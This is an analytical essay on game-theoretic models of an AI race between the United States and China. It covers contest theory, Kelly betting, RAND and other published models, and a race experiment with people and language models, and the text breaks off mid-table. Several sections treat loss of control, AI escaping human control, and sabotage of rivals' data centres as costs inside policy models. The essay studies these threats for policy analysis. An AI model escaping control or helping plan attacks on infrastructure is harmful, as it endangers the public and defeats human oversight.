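No fixed pair of stakes is stable in an all-pay auction. If both countries stake 25, either can win outright by staking 26, and the bidding goes on until the stakes approach 100 and one of them would rather drop out. Once it has, the other could win with almost nothing, and the bidding starts again. In equilibrium each country has to be unpredictable and is equally likely to stake any amount from 0 to 100. Against such a rival, a stake of 30 wins 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, which is what it cost. Every other stake breaks even in the same way. Each country spends 50 on average, and together they spend the whole prize. (Half the time they spend more than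 the prize is worth.)

A steepness parameter R connects the two models. The chance of winning becomes

xᴿ/(xᴿ + yᴿ)

The contest is the basic Tullock contest at R = 1 and the all-pay auction at infinite R. Up to R = 2, each of two equal rivals spends R/4 of the prize. Above 2, the same formula would have them together spend more than the prize, a possibility Tullock discussed at length. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that their combined spending cannot exceed the prize on average in equilibrium, because a player can always stake nothing and lose nothing. The players randomise their stakes, and if they can stake any amount, their combined expected spending equals the prize.

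| Steepness R | Chance of winning with twice the rival's stake | Average stake of each | Average total | Expected gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 37.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 89% | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Infinite | 100% | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Goertzel's figure is therefore right for a race in which staking twice as much as the rival wins about 80% of the time or more. In the two-by-two game, an all-in country was assumed to beat a prudent one 90% of the time. If going all in means staking twice as much as the prudent country, R is about 3.2 and the rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. If it means staking nine times as much, R is 1 and they spend half the prize's value. Nobody has measured R for AI. It should be high if progress depends mostly on computing power, which money can buy,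 and lower if progress depends on ideas that either side might have first or can copy.

Complete dissipation would also be a problem for Goertzel's argument. If rivals spend the whole prize on average, each expects to gain nothing from the race. Because the prize already includes the harm of coming second, a country could withdraw and be no worse off. Going all-in therefore cannot be strictly better than every alternative in such a race. The gain from going all-in can be large only if the rivals leave a good part of the prize unspent.

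Corchón's survey includes contests in which effort makes the prize more valuable, as research does, so not all spending is wasted. If every dollar staked adds 50 cents to the prize in the basic contest, two equal rivals stake 50 each instead of 25. Together they stake 100, as much as the original prize, but they get half of that back as better technology.

### More than two contestants

With n equal contestants, total spending is R(n − 1)/n of the prize, as long as that doesn't exceed the whole prize. At R = 1, ten contestants each stake only 9% of the prize but together spend 90%. Larger groups also use up the whole prize at a lower steepness, R. According to *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), n equal players do so once R reaches n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two players, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten. *Optimal Sequential Contests* finds that even a small number of players can use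 up almost the whole prize if they move one after another.

So the claim fits competition among AI firms better than competition between two governments. It also fits Goertzel's remark that each firm chooses a sensible bet for itself while nobody manages the total. If the United States and China each have five equal firms, and every firm competes for itself, each country's firms together stake 45, compared with the 25 that each country would stake as a single player.

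Each country can, however, reduce some of the excess on its own. If China's firms go on staking 45, the United States does best by staking about 22 in total. If the US government could hold its firms to that, the country's expected gain would rise from 5 to about 11, with no concession from China. Its chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 33%, so the government would have to value the net gain enough to accept worse odds. In this example, at least half of the excess comes from rivalry among domestic firms.

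### What the rivals believe and want

In a two-player Tullock contest, overconfidence lowers spending, although Goertzel's phrase about rivals who "each believe they can win" suggests that confidence raises it. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models a player who overestimates the effect of his own effort by a factor λ, and finds that overconfidence lowers spending when λ is larger than the number of players minus one. With two players, any overconfidence is enough. If both countries think each dollar they spend counts double, they stake about 22 each instead of 25, because each believes it is comfortably ahead and sees less need to add more. The paper notes that this runs counter to earlier research.

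Envy raises spending much more reliably. Suppose each country wants to maximise its own gain minus its rival's, so it values a dollar its rival loses as much as a dollar it gains. In the basic contest with R = 1, each then stakes 50, and together they spend the whole prize. The best reply also varies much less with the rival's stake. It is 46 against a stake of 25, 49 against 64 and 41 against 100. No stake is strictly dominant, but staking about half the prize is close to the best choice against any serious rival.

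*Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* (2018) reaches a related result by studying which behaviour survives when successful players in a small population replace less successful ones. Doing better than one's competitors matters more than doing well, so players spend more than they would in a Nash equilibrium. If all of them are likely enough to take part, their expected spending can exceed the prize when R is above 1.

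This is a plausible route to Goertzel's conclusion, since governments that see each other as military rivals do compare themselves in this way. But to spend the whole prize at R = 1, a government must count its rival's losses in full as its own gains. Dread of losing is not enough, because it makes the prize larger and raises the stake in proportion, so the share of the prize spent stays the same.

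### Unequal rivals

Goertzel is right that, other things equal, an even match leads to the most spending. If the prize is worth 100 to one country and 50 to the other, Corchón's formulas give stakes of about 22 and 11 in the basic contest. The total is 33, compared with 50 when both value the prize at 100. Part of this fall occurs because one country values the prize less, but two rivals who each valued it at 75 would together spend 37.5, so inequality lowers spending by itself.

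The effect is stronger in an all-pay auction, where the higher stake always wins. With the same valuations of 100 and 50, the country that values the prize less stakes nothing half the time. The average stakes are 25 and 12.5, for a total of 37.5, compared with 100 when both countries value the prize at 100. Total stakes therefore equal the value of the prize only if a slightly higher stake greatly improves the chance of winning and the rivals are closely matched.

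Suppose American export controls double what China has to pay for the same computing power, while both countries value winning at 100. Each then spends about 22 in the basic contest, but China gets half as much computing power for its money. The controls lower China's chance of winning from one in two to one in three, but reduce total spending only from 50 to 44. If one country instead has a head start that would give it an 80% chance of winning if both spent the same, each spends 16.

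A truce can also lose its appeal when one rival values the prize much more than the other. Two equal rivals would rather draw lots for the prize than spend 25 each for the same even chance. But Corchón shows that a player does better by competing than by accepting an even draw if it values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its rival does. If the American government valued AI leadership three times as highly as the Chinese government did, mutual restraint with even odds would leave the United States worse off than competing, so the game would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

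### Races with many rounds

AI rivals also see how they are doing and can adjust their spending. In a best-of-three version of the basic contest, with a prize of 100, each side spends about 16 on the first battle. The winner then spends 14 on the second battle and the loser only 5, because the loser would have to win twice more to take the prize. If the loser wins the second battle, both spend 25 on the third. Expected spending by both sides totals 64, which is more than in a single battle but still well below the value of the prize.

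Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, study this discouragement in general and prove that it can persist however long the contest is, because an early win keeps counting until the end. In a tug-of-war, where a player wins by getting a set number of battles ahead, total spending stays below the prize by a fixed share even if the required lead is enormous. Long before the end, the player who is behind has more or less given up, and the leader no longer has to spend much.

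The result changes when leads are fragile. If a player has to win many battles in a row, a single loss wipes out the lead, and spending approaches the whole prize as the required run gets longer. Deng and colleagues find the same in a model of competition over emerging technology. One firm holds the lead, but shocks to technology or demand can reopen the competition in any round, and whoever leads after the last round takes the prize. Their examples of displaced leaders include Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster. Deng and colleagues show that spending comes close to the whole prize only if each player is almost certain to be in a very weak position at some point before the end.

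This is the best support in contest theory for Goertzel's figure, but it depends on the awkward assumption that a lead in AI is easy to lose until the final round and decisive after it. If an early lead instead grows because AI speeds up AI research, the laggard should become discouraged. The model also adds up spending over a very long contest, so two countries could spend the prize's full value out of income over several decades without ever being all-in.

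### Choosing how much risk to take

Two countries can stake the same amount but take very different risks. One might fund a dependable line of research from income, while the other borrows to fund a long shot. If only the winner gets the prize, a country may want more risk even if it doesn't raise the average return.

The competitive versions of the Kelly problem isolate the choice of how much to stake. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover 2011, first published in 1980) considers two investors who start with equal capital, invest in the same market and each want only to finish with more money than the other. The Kelly portfolio is the best choice once each may take a fair gamble with his starting money, as in Bell and Cover's 1988 paper.

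This is because the ratio of the rival's final wealth to the Kelly gambler's averages at most 1, whatever portfolio the rival chooses. With the 60% coin, a rival who stakes everything ends up with 2/1.2 = 1.67 times the Kelly gambler's wealth if he wins and nothing if he loses, so the ratio averages exactly 1. If the Kelly gambler first swaps his dollar for a random sum between zero and two, as before, a rival who would otherwise have had r times the gambler's wealth finishes ahead with probability r/2, or with certainty if r is above 2. Since r averages at most 1, no rival can finish ahead more than half the time.

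This side bet costs nothing on average and does not change the main investment, but a country cannot easily buy one. A small budget for unusual research might come close without overstretching the country's finances. The result also assumes that one investor's stake does not affect what the other earns. In *Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game*, Drokin and Zhitlukhin (2019) let investors compete for the same payoffs and still find a unique strategy that is optimal for growth in relative wealth. *Asymptotic minimization of expected time to reach* (2020) studies a similar market and a strategy similar to Kelly's rule, under which a gambler who gives a horse a 30% chance of winning bets 30% of his money on it.

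Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, assume that an investor wants to maximize her expected share of the two investors' combined wealth. They find that if her rival bets more than the Kelly fraction, she should bet less than he does. In the coin example, with equal starting wealth and a single toss, her best reply is to stake about 22% against a rival who stakes 50%, 34% against one who stakes 80%, and 59% against one who stakes 95%. All three replies are above the Kelly fraction of 20%, so a reckless rival is a reason to bet more than that fraction.

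The two investors therefore cannot both overbet in equilibrium, since each would have to stake less than the other. This counts against Goertzel, although the model excludes borrowing, and Lo and colleagues take the rival's behaviour as fixed. If the rival strays only slightly from the Kelly fraction, an investor who starts out richer should stray in the same direction, so that their wealth rises and falls together and she stays ahead, while one who starts out poorer should stray in the opposite direction.

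Research races give more support to overbetting, because the runner-up may get nothing for coming close. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that competing firms tend to choose projects that are too risky and too similar. Suppose a cautious project produces a technology worth 10 for certain, while a gamble has a 60% chance of producing one worth 11 and otherwise produces nothing. The gamble is worth only 6.6 on average, but it beats a cautious rival 60% of the time. Against a rival who gambles, gambling wins half the time and caution only 40%. A country that cares only about winning therefore does better to gamble, whatever its rival does. If both gamble, each still wins half the time, but the better of the two technologies is worth 9.2 on average instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma over risk, and it does not depend on how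 much either side spends.

The similarity of the projects has a different cause. If one country switches to a different approach, there are more cases in which only one country succeeds. The country that switched wins only half of these extra cases, so it gets half the benefit but may have to pay the whole cost of switching. Two rivals could therefore both back the same approach to AI even if the world would be better off if they tried different ones.

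Whether to gamble also depends on who is ahead. Suppose one country leads by two points before the last round, and each country's progress in that round follows a bell curve with the same average. The standard deviation is 1 point for safe research and 3 points for risky research. The laggard wins about 8% of the time if both countries play safe, 26% if only one gambles, and 32% if both do. So the laggard does better by gambling and the leader does better by playing safe, whatever the other does.

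Axel Anderson and Luís Cabral found the same pattern in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?* (2007), a model of a continuing race in which players choose how variable their progress is but not its average. Patient players take risks when they are far behind and play safe when they are far ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks when they are nearly level, so one of them soon gets well ahead. That partly supports Goertzel, because he assumes that the two countries are progressing at roughly the same rate. Each government's beliefs about its position also matter. In the example, two countries that each think they are two points behind will both gamble, although at least one of them is wrong.

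## Published models of the US-China race

The earliest formal model of a race to advanced AI is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In the model, several teams compete, and each decides how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, but skipping them makes it more likely that the winner's AI causes a disaster. Enmity between the teams also makes disaster more likely, and so can knowing too much about a rival's progress. Later models replace the teams with the United States and China. Most keep the original choice between speed and caution, so their results don't apply directly to how much money a country stakes.

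### RAND's game of two speeds

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race in which each country chooses a baseline or an accelerated pace. A country accelerates by moving resources out of risk reduction, without spending or borrowing more. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is below one half.

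If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the dangers of hurried development, such as new weapons in the hands of amateurs, AI that escapes human control, or war between great powers. The table shows what a country can expect.

| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | ½A + ½B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | ½A + ½B − c |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

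(½ − x)(A − B) > c

This is the earlier condition for all-in to be dominant, in different notation. Suppose again that winning is worth 100 more than losing, that the slower country wins 10% of the time, and that the cost is 24. The left side is 40, which is more than the cost, so both countries accelerate.

The two games have different equilibria once the cost is above 40. At a cost of 50, a country that accelerates alone gains 40 but loses 50, so it does better to stay at baseline if its rival does. If the rival is already accelerating, the country will bear the 50 anyway, and it still gains 40 by accelerating too. Mutual baseline and mutual acceleration are therefore both stable, as in a stag hunt, though Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game". In the earlier game, the all-in country bore the expected loss alone, so any loss above 40 made prudence dominant.

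Under the RAND game's formulas, a country should stay at baseline only if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above 40/c, where c is the cost. That threshold is 80% when c is 50 and 50% when c is 80.

The stag hunt arises from the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If each accelerating country instead exposed both countries to a further risk of the same size, that risk would lower a country's expected payoff from accelerating by the same amount whether or not its rival accelerated. Accelerating would be the dominant strategy if this loss was below 40, and baseline would be dominant if it was above 40, so there would be no stag hunt. If the second country added much more danger than the first, the result could even be a game of chicken, which Abraham and colleagues consider generally unrealistic for AGI. They list extra danger from two accelerating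 countries as a possible change for future work.

In a second version of the model, AGI might arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have. Suppose each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. In the example with a cost of 24, the baseline pace is the best reply to baseline only if it earns higher interim returns than accelerating alone would. The difference has to be at least 1.8 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 16 if the chance is 50%.

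In Baseline, restraint can hold without such an advantage if the countries can change pace and each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. If interim returns are the same on every path, the formulas imply that restraint can hold in the example as long as AGI has less than a 60% chance of arriving in any one round. This is encouraging, but the result is easier to get because the model ignores leads. The odds in each round depend only on the paces chosen in that round, so a country that has just spent a year racing starts the next year with no lead over its rival.

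### Sabotage as a move

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, gives the two countries a more aggressive option, sabotage. The game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Sabotage can be a dominant strategy only if a country gains something from its rival's loss. Suppose, for example, that AI would add 10 to each country's economy, and that an act of sabotage reduces the saboteur's gain by 1 and the victim's by 4. Countries that cared only about their own growth would not sabotage each other. But suppose each also values a lead over its rival, at half a unit of growth for each unit of lead. A country then gets 10.5 if it alone sabotages and 10 if neither does. If its rival sabotages it, it gets 5 by sabotaging in return and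 4.5 by not doing so. Both countries therefore sabotage, and each ends up with 5.

Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated play, and preemptive strikes. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Only his last extension, in which risks such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and proliferation build up over time, could create conditions for cooperation.

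He therefore disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about repetition, which makes competition worse in his model and restraint easier to sustain in theirs. Either can happen, because a country may be unable to retaliate after its rival successfully sabotages it, strikes first or gains a decisive lead.

Sabotage can also serve as a threat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes methods ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. If deterrence succeeds, neither country has to carry out its sabotage, unlike in Root's one-shot game, where both do.

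A credible threat of this kind would weaken Goertzel's argument, because a prudent country could respond to an all-in rival without matching its stake. In the earlier two-by-two game, the all-in country beats a prudent one 90% of the time. If the prudent country can attempt sabotage, and successful sabotage makes the odds even, going all-in stops being the dominant strategy once sabotage works more than 40% of the time. The attacked country has probably borrowed to build the data centres it loses, so the attack could also set off the financial crisis.

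But the calculation leaves out retaliation, and a war could harm both countries far more than a financial crisis would. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### When self-interest favours a pause

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when pure self-interest would lead a country to halt work on artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work). In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause, and four variables determine which choice is better.

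- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in things like computing power and research progress.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a country that loses the race gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence falls on both countries. The unit is the value of winning safely, so a cost of 2 is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty determines how much luck matters. When it is low, a small lead nearly settles the race.

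In this model, a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A pausing country takes no such risk but can still win, so a "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. With low uncertainty (0.1) and two equal countries, the pausing one beats a racing rival 18% of the time.

The table shows the harm from losing control, calculated with the paper's formulas for the case in which the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1.

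| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

For two equal countries, racing is dominant if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Pausing is dominant if losing control is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each country prefers to do what it expects the other to do. Unlike in the RAND model, pausing can be dominant in this one because only the winner's carelessness does harm. A country that pauses while its rival races may still win and thereby prevent the disaster.

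Roussel and colleagues' formulas suggest that whether a lead makes racing more or less tempting depends on the cost, although the researchers write that the temptation peaks when the countries are neck and neck. At a cost of 2, two equal countries can sustain a pause if they trust each other. But if the leader has a 73% chance of winning, the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. At a cost of 5, equal countries still need trust to pause, while a leader with a 73% chance pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then pauses too.

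A smaller advantage for the winner and greater uncertainty both make a pause easier to sustain. If the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, or uncertainty doubles to 0.2, the lowest cost at which two equal countries can sustain a pause drops from 1.6 to about 0.8.

The 15% risk from racing is the least reliable input. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But researchers' general fears about AI do not measure how much danger racing adds, and the model assumes that pausing removes all of it. The same number determines how much faster a racing country moves. If the risk were 5%, a racing country would have only a 62% chance of beating an equal rival that paused, and a pause would be possible only if the harm from losing control were at least 2.9.

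Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, international summits, new AI safety institutes, and polls as evidence that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows worry but doesn't estimate the cost. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account from the same research group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, treats whether the conditions for a moratorium currently hold as a separate question.

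Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) is the rational choice for each state. Restraint is not the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so their claim requires a different game. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that states can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If their first claim is right, verification could be enough to make an agreement last, but it would not be enough in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

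### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

Much of the public argument is about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, responds to two people who think restraint is hopeless. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a safety treaty would be very unstable because either side could easily break out of it. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and "firing" it are the same act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

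In the post's model, each country either builds superintelligence or does not. If neither builds, both get 0. If someone builds and keeps control, the winner gains W and the loser loses W. If the winner loses control, which has a probability of q, both lose D. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so a country is tempted to break a mutual pause only if

q < W/(W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold chance of doom is 50%, which is roughly Ash's figure. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, so a pause can be stable. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. The AI researcher Katja Grace had argued in earlier posts that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

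A reader objected in the comments that the benefit of winning might equal or exceed the harm of doom. The same reader suggested that a leader might hope AI will cure ageing in time to save their own life, which would make a gamble more attractive to that leader than to the country.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes the opposite view and describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but fear losing the race more. The article calls ignoring the risk rational, because only the winner would enjoy supremacy while the risk of extinction falls on everyone. This reasoning holds if the rival is going to race anyway, since most of the danger then exists whatever a country does. But if the rival pauses, a country that races creates the danger itself and has to take it into account.

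In the LessWrong model, fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody loses if neither country builds. But it does make a pause harder to reach. If doom has a 20% chance and is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If losing is also three times as bad as winning is good, the country has to be at least 62% sure.

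The RAND model supports the Lowy Institute's argument more strongly. In that model, somebody always develops AGI, even if both countries hold back, so a country that restrains itself can still come second. A − B grows as second place gets worse, and acceleration is dominant once A − B is large enough. The reply is therefore stronger against an agreement to slow down than against one to stop. An agreement to make prudent stakes is a slowdown, so fear of coming second fully supports Goertzel's position.

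An article in Lawfare argues that the closer the competition for a powerful military technology, the more sense a truce makes. The version published by LawAI also argues that cooperation could help both powers get transformative AI at around the same time, which would remove much of the fear of coming second. Roussel and colleagues' results support the first claim only when losing control of AI would be moderately harmful. If it would be very harmful, a clear lead makes mutual pausing more secure, because the leader then has less reason to race.

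Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and argues that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions ("throttling") to get a mutual deal. Such a refusal would resemble the case in which the leader would rather pause but the laggard keeps racing.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also arrive at a stag hunt, but by a different argument. They describe a race as a competition for something that only one side can have and that neither can stop the other from using. AI models are nearly the reverse. OpenAI can block Chinese users, but one person's use of a model hardly reduces what is left for others, and anyone can run the open models released by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Babic and Wong conclude that the two countries would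 gain more together, through trade and by avoiding dangerous mistakes, than either could alone.

Babic and Wong may be right about those gains, but the fact that millions of people can share a model does not determine which game the countries are playing, because only one country can be the leading military power. In the earlier example, the prisoner's dilemma became a stag hunt only if joint restraint brought each country an extra gain of more than 16. They do not estimate how much cooperation would bring.

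### From speed and safety to the size of the stake

The models differ most in what the countries choose and in who suffers when a gamble fails.

| Work | Choice | Winner's advantage | Who bears the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Money staked | Most of the gains | Mainly the country that overstakes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Abraham and colleagues | Speed, at the expense of safety | Any size | Both, once either accelerates | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |
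| Root | Sabotage or cooperation | Larger with "wonder weapons" | Both, in the last extension | Mutual sabotage, with cooperation possible in the last extension |
| Roussel and colleagues | Race or pause for safety | From nothing to everything | Both, if the winner loses control | Any of four outcomes |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Build or do not build | Winner takes from loser | Both, if the winner loses control | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt |

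The effect of the winner's advantage applies most directly to money. In the RAND example, halving the gap between winning and losing also halves the gain from accelerating, from 40 to 20. That is less than the cost of 24, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears. The same happens in the earlier game over stakes. RAND has also studied whether rivals could erode an early AGI lead through investment and imitation, or whether the leader could entrench itself. The answer could change the result of any of these models.

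The results about trust carry over less well because they depend on a harm that reaches both countries as soon as one of them races, while a financial crisis mostly hurts the country that borrowed. That is why the basic game over stakes always had a dominant choice. The LessWrong post therefore does not refute Goertzel. A race to build superintelligence could be a stag hunt while the race to finance it is a prisoner's dilemma. The post's own example of a prisoner's dilemma, building nuclear weapons, is closer to his argument. Each country pays 1 to build, a country that builds alone takes 2 from its rival, and if both build, neither gains anything for the money.

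The two races are connected, though, because spending more speeds up the work. In the earlier game, going all-in reduced a country's expected payoff by 24 because it risked a crisis. Suppose the faster work also creates a danger that lowers each country's payoff by 20 as soon as either one goes all-in.

| | China prudent | China all-in |
|---|---|---|
| United States prudent | 50, 50 | −10, 46 |
| United States all-in | 46, −10 | 6, 6 |

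Neither loss alone outweighs the gain of 40 from going all-in against a prudent rival, but the two together do. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which each country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. A government that takes loss of control seriously therefore has a reason, missing from Goertzel's argument, to limit its stake.

A country's spending on AI and the danger it creates do not always rise together. It can skip safety tests without borrowing more, and it can borrow heavily for safety research or for data centres that run existing models. Both countries could therefore still stake everything on AI under a safety treaty, or neglect safety under a spending treaty.

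None of the models described here includes debt. The interim returns in the RAND model come closest, since interest payments would reduce what an accelerating country earns before AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and the prize is worth 100, a loss of more than 1.8 a year from accelerating would make baseline the best response to a rival that stays at baseline. Slower spending could therefore be in a country's own interest if AGI is a long way off and its rival also holds back.

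Debt could also make a pause harder. In the models, the only drawback of pausing is a lower chance of winning, but a country that has borrowed to build data centres needs revenue by the time its loans fall due. If a pause delayed that revenue, it could bring on the crisis that a prudent stake would have avoided. A country that is already all-in therefore has a reason to keep racing even if its rival pauses.

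## Experiments with people, AI models and simulated crises

The models so far assume that each player works out which choice has the highest payoff and then makes it. Experiments can test whether people do this when their earnings depend on their choices, but not whether the payoffs resemble those of a real race, because the designers set the payoffs.

### An AI race for two pounds

The closest experiment to the race between the United States and China is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online, 340 of whom finished the game. They played in pairs, each running an imaginary technology company. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also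 earned more in each round. Players earned 2 each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The company that went furthest won a prize of 100, worth £2, which was split if the companies tied.

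The winner, or players who tied, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who came second kept the earnings from each round and faced no setback. The setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, so it is closer to Goertzel's financial crisis than to the shared disasters in most models of the race.

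The theory is simplest for players who never change course. Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe expect half the prize plus 9, or 59 each. Without the setback, two who always choose Unsafe would get 68 each, and one who chose Unsafe alone would get 121.6 and leave the rival 5.4. If r is the maximum risk, mutual Safe play is stable when

59 ≥ 121.6(1 − r)

and mutual Unsafe play is stable when

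68(1 − r) ≥ 5.4

Fernández Domingos and Han calculate from these conditions that only mutual Unsafe play is stable when the maximum risk is below about 0.52, and only mutual Safe play is stable when it is above about 0.92. Both are stable between those values, as in a stag hunt.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both Unsafe | Game between players who never change course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
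| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | Stag hunt |

By this measure, none of the three groups played a prisoner's dilemma, which requires a maximum risk between about 13% and 52%. In the 60% group, a player who had to stick to one choice should have picked Safe only if at least 68% sure that the rival would too. In the 90% group, that threshold was 3%. Despite this difference, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group.

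Players could change course during the race, though, which makes always choosing Safe a poor plan. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that choice brings only a 10% chance of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore also considered players who start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. With these strategies included, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the groups. In the 90% group, the only equilibrium is to start Safe and copy, and two players who do that never choose Unsafe.

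They put these strategies into an evolutionary model, in which players imitate whoever is doing well. With its main settings, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe about 99% of the time at the lowest maximum risk, 98% at the middle level and 2% at the highest. Real players chose Unsafe less often than predicted at the two lower levels and far more often at the highest. The model comes close to their behaviour only when it includes a lot of random choice.

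Both predictions that the researchers registered before collecting data failed. People were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. People did choose Unsafe somewhat more often in the 10% group (a difference of about a third of a standard deviation). But the lower risk may not be the reason, because Fernández Domingos and Han added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

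The rival's last choice was a better predictor of what a player would do. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. A player for whom racing was a dominant strategy would have no reason to react like this. The size of the effect depends on the statistical method. Among players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds were 1.8 times as high in the main analysis, but only 1.3 times as high in an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline, where the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

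The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe, a barely statistically significant result. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position across all situations, being behind did not increase Unsafe play. They also looked for the effect only after their original predictions had failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

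For two governments, the most useful result is probably that players copied each other. This suggests that restraint by one side can encourage restraint by the other, which would matter if Washington and Beijing react to each other as these players did. But every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether rivalry itself makes people take more risks. Nobody could borrow, and a setback could come only after the race was over, so no player ran out of money halfway. The stakes were also far smaller than a country's banks, since players risked only £2 on behalf of an imaginary company.

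### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. This study followed in August, and Fernández Domingos and Han worked on it too. The table compares how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
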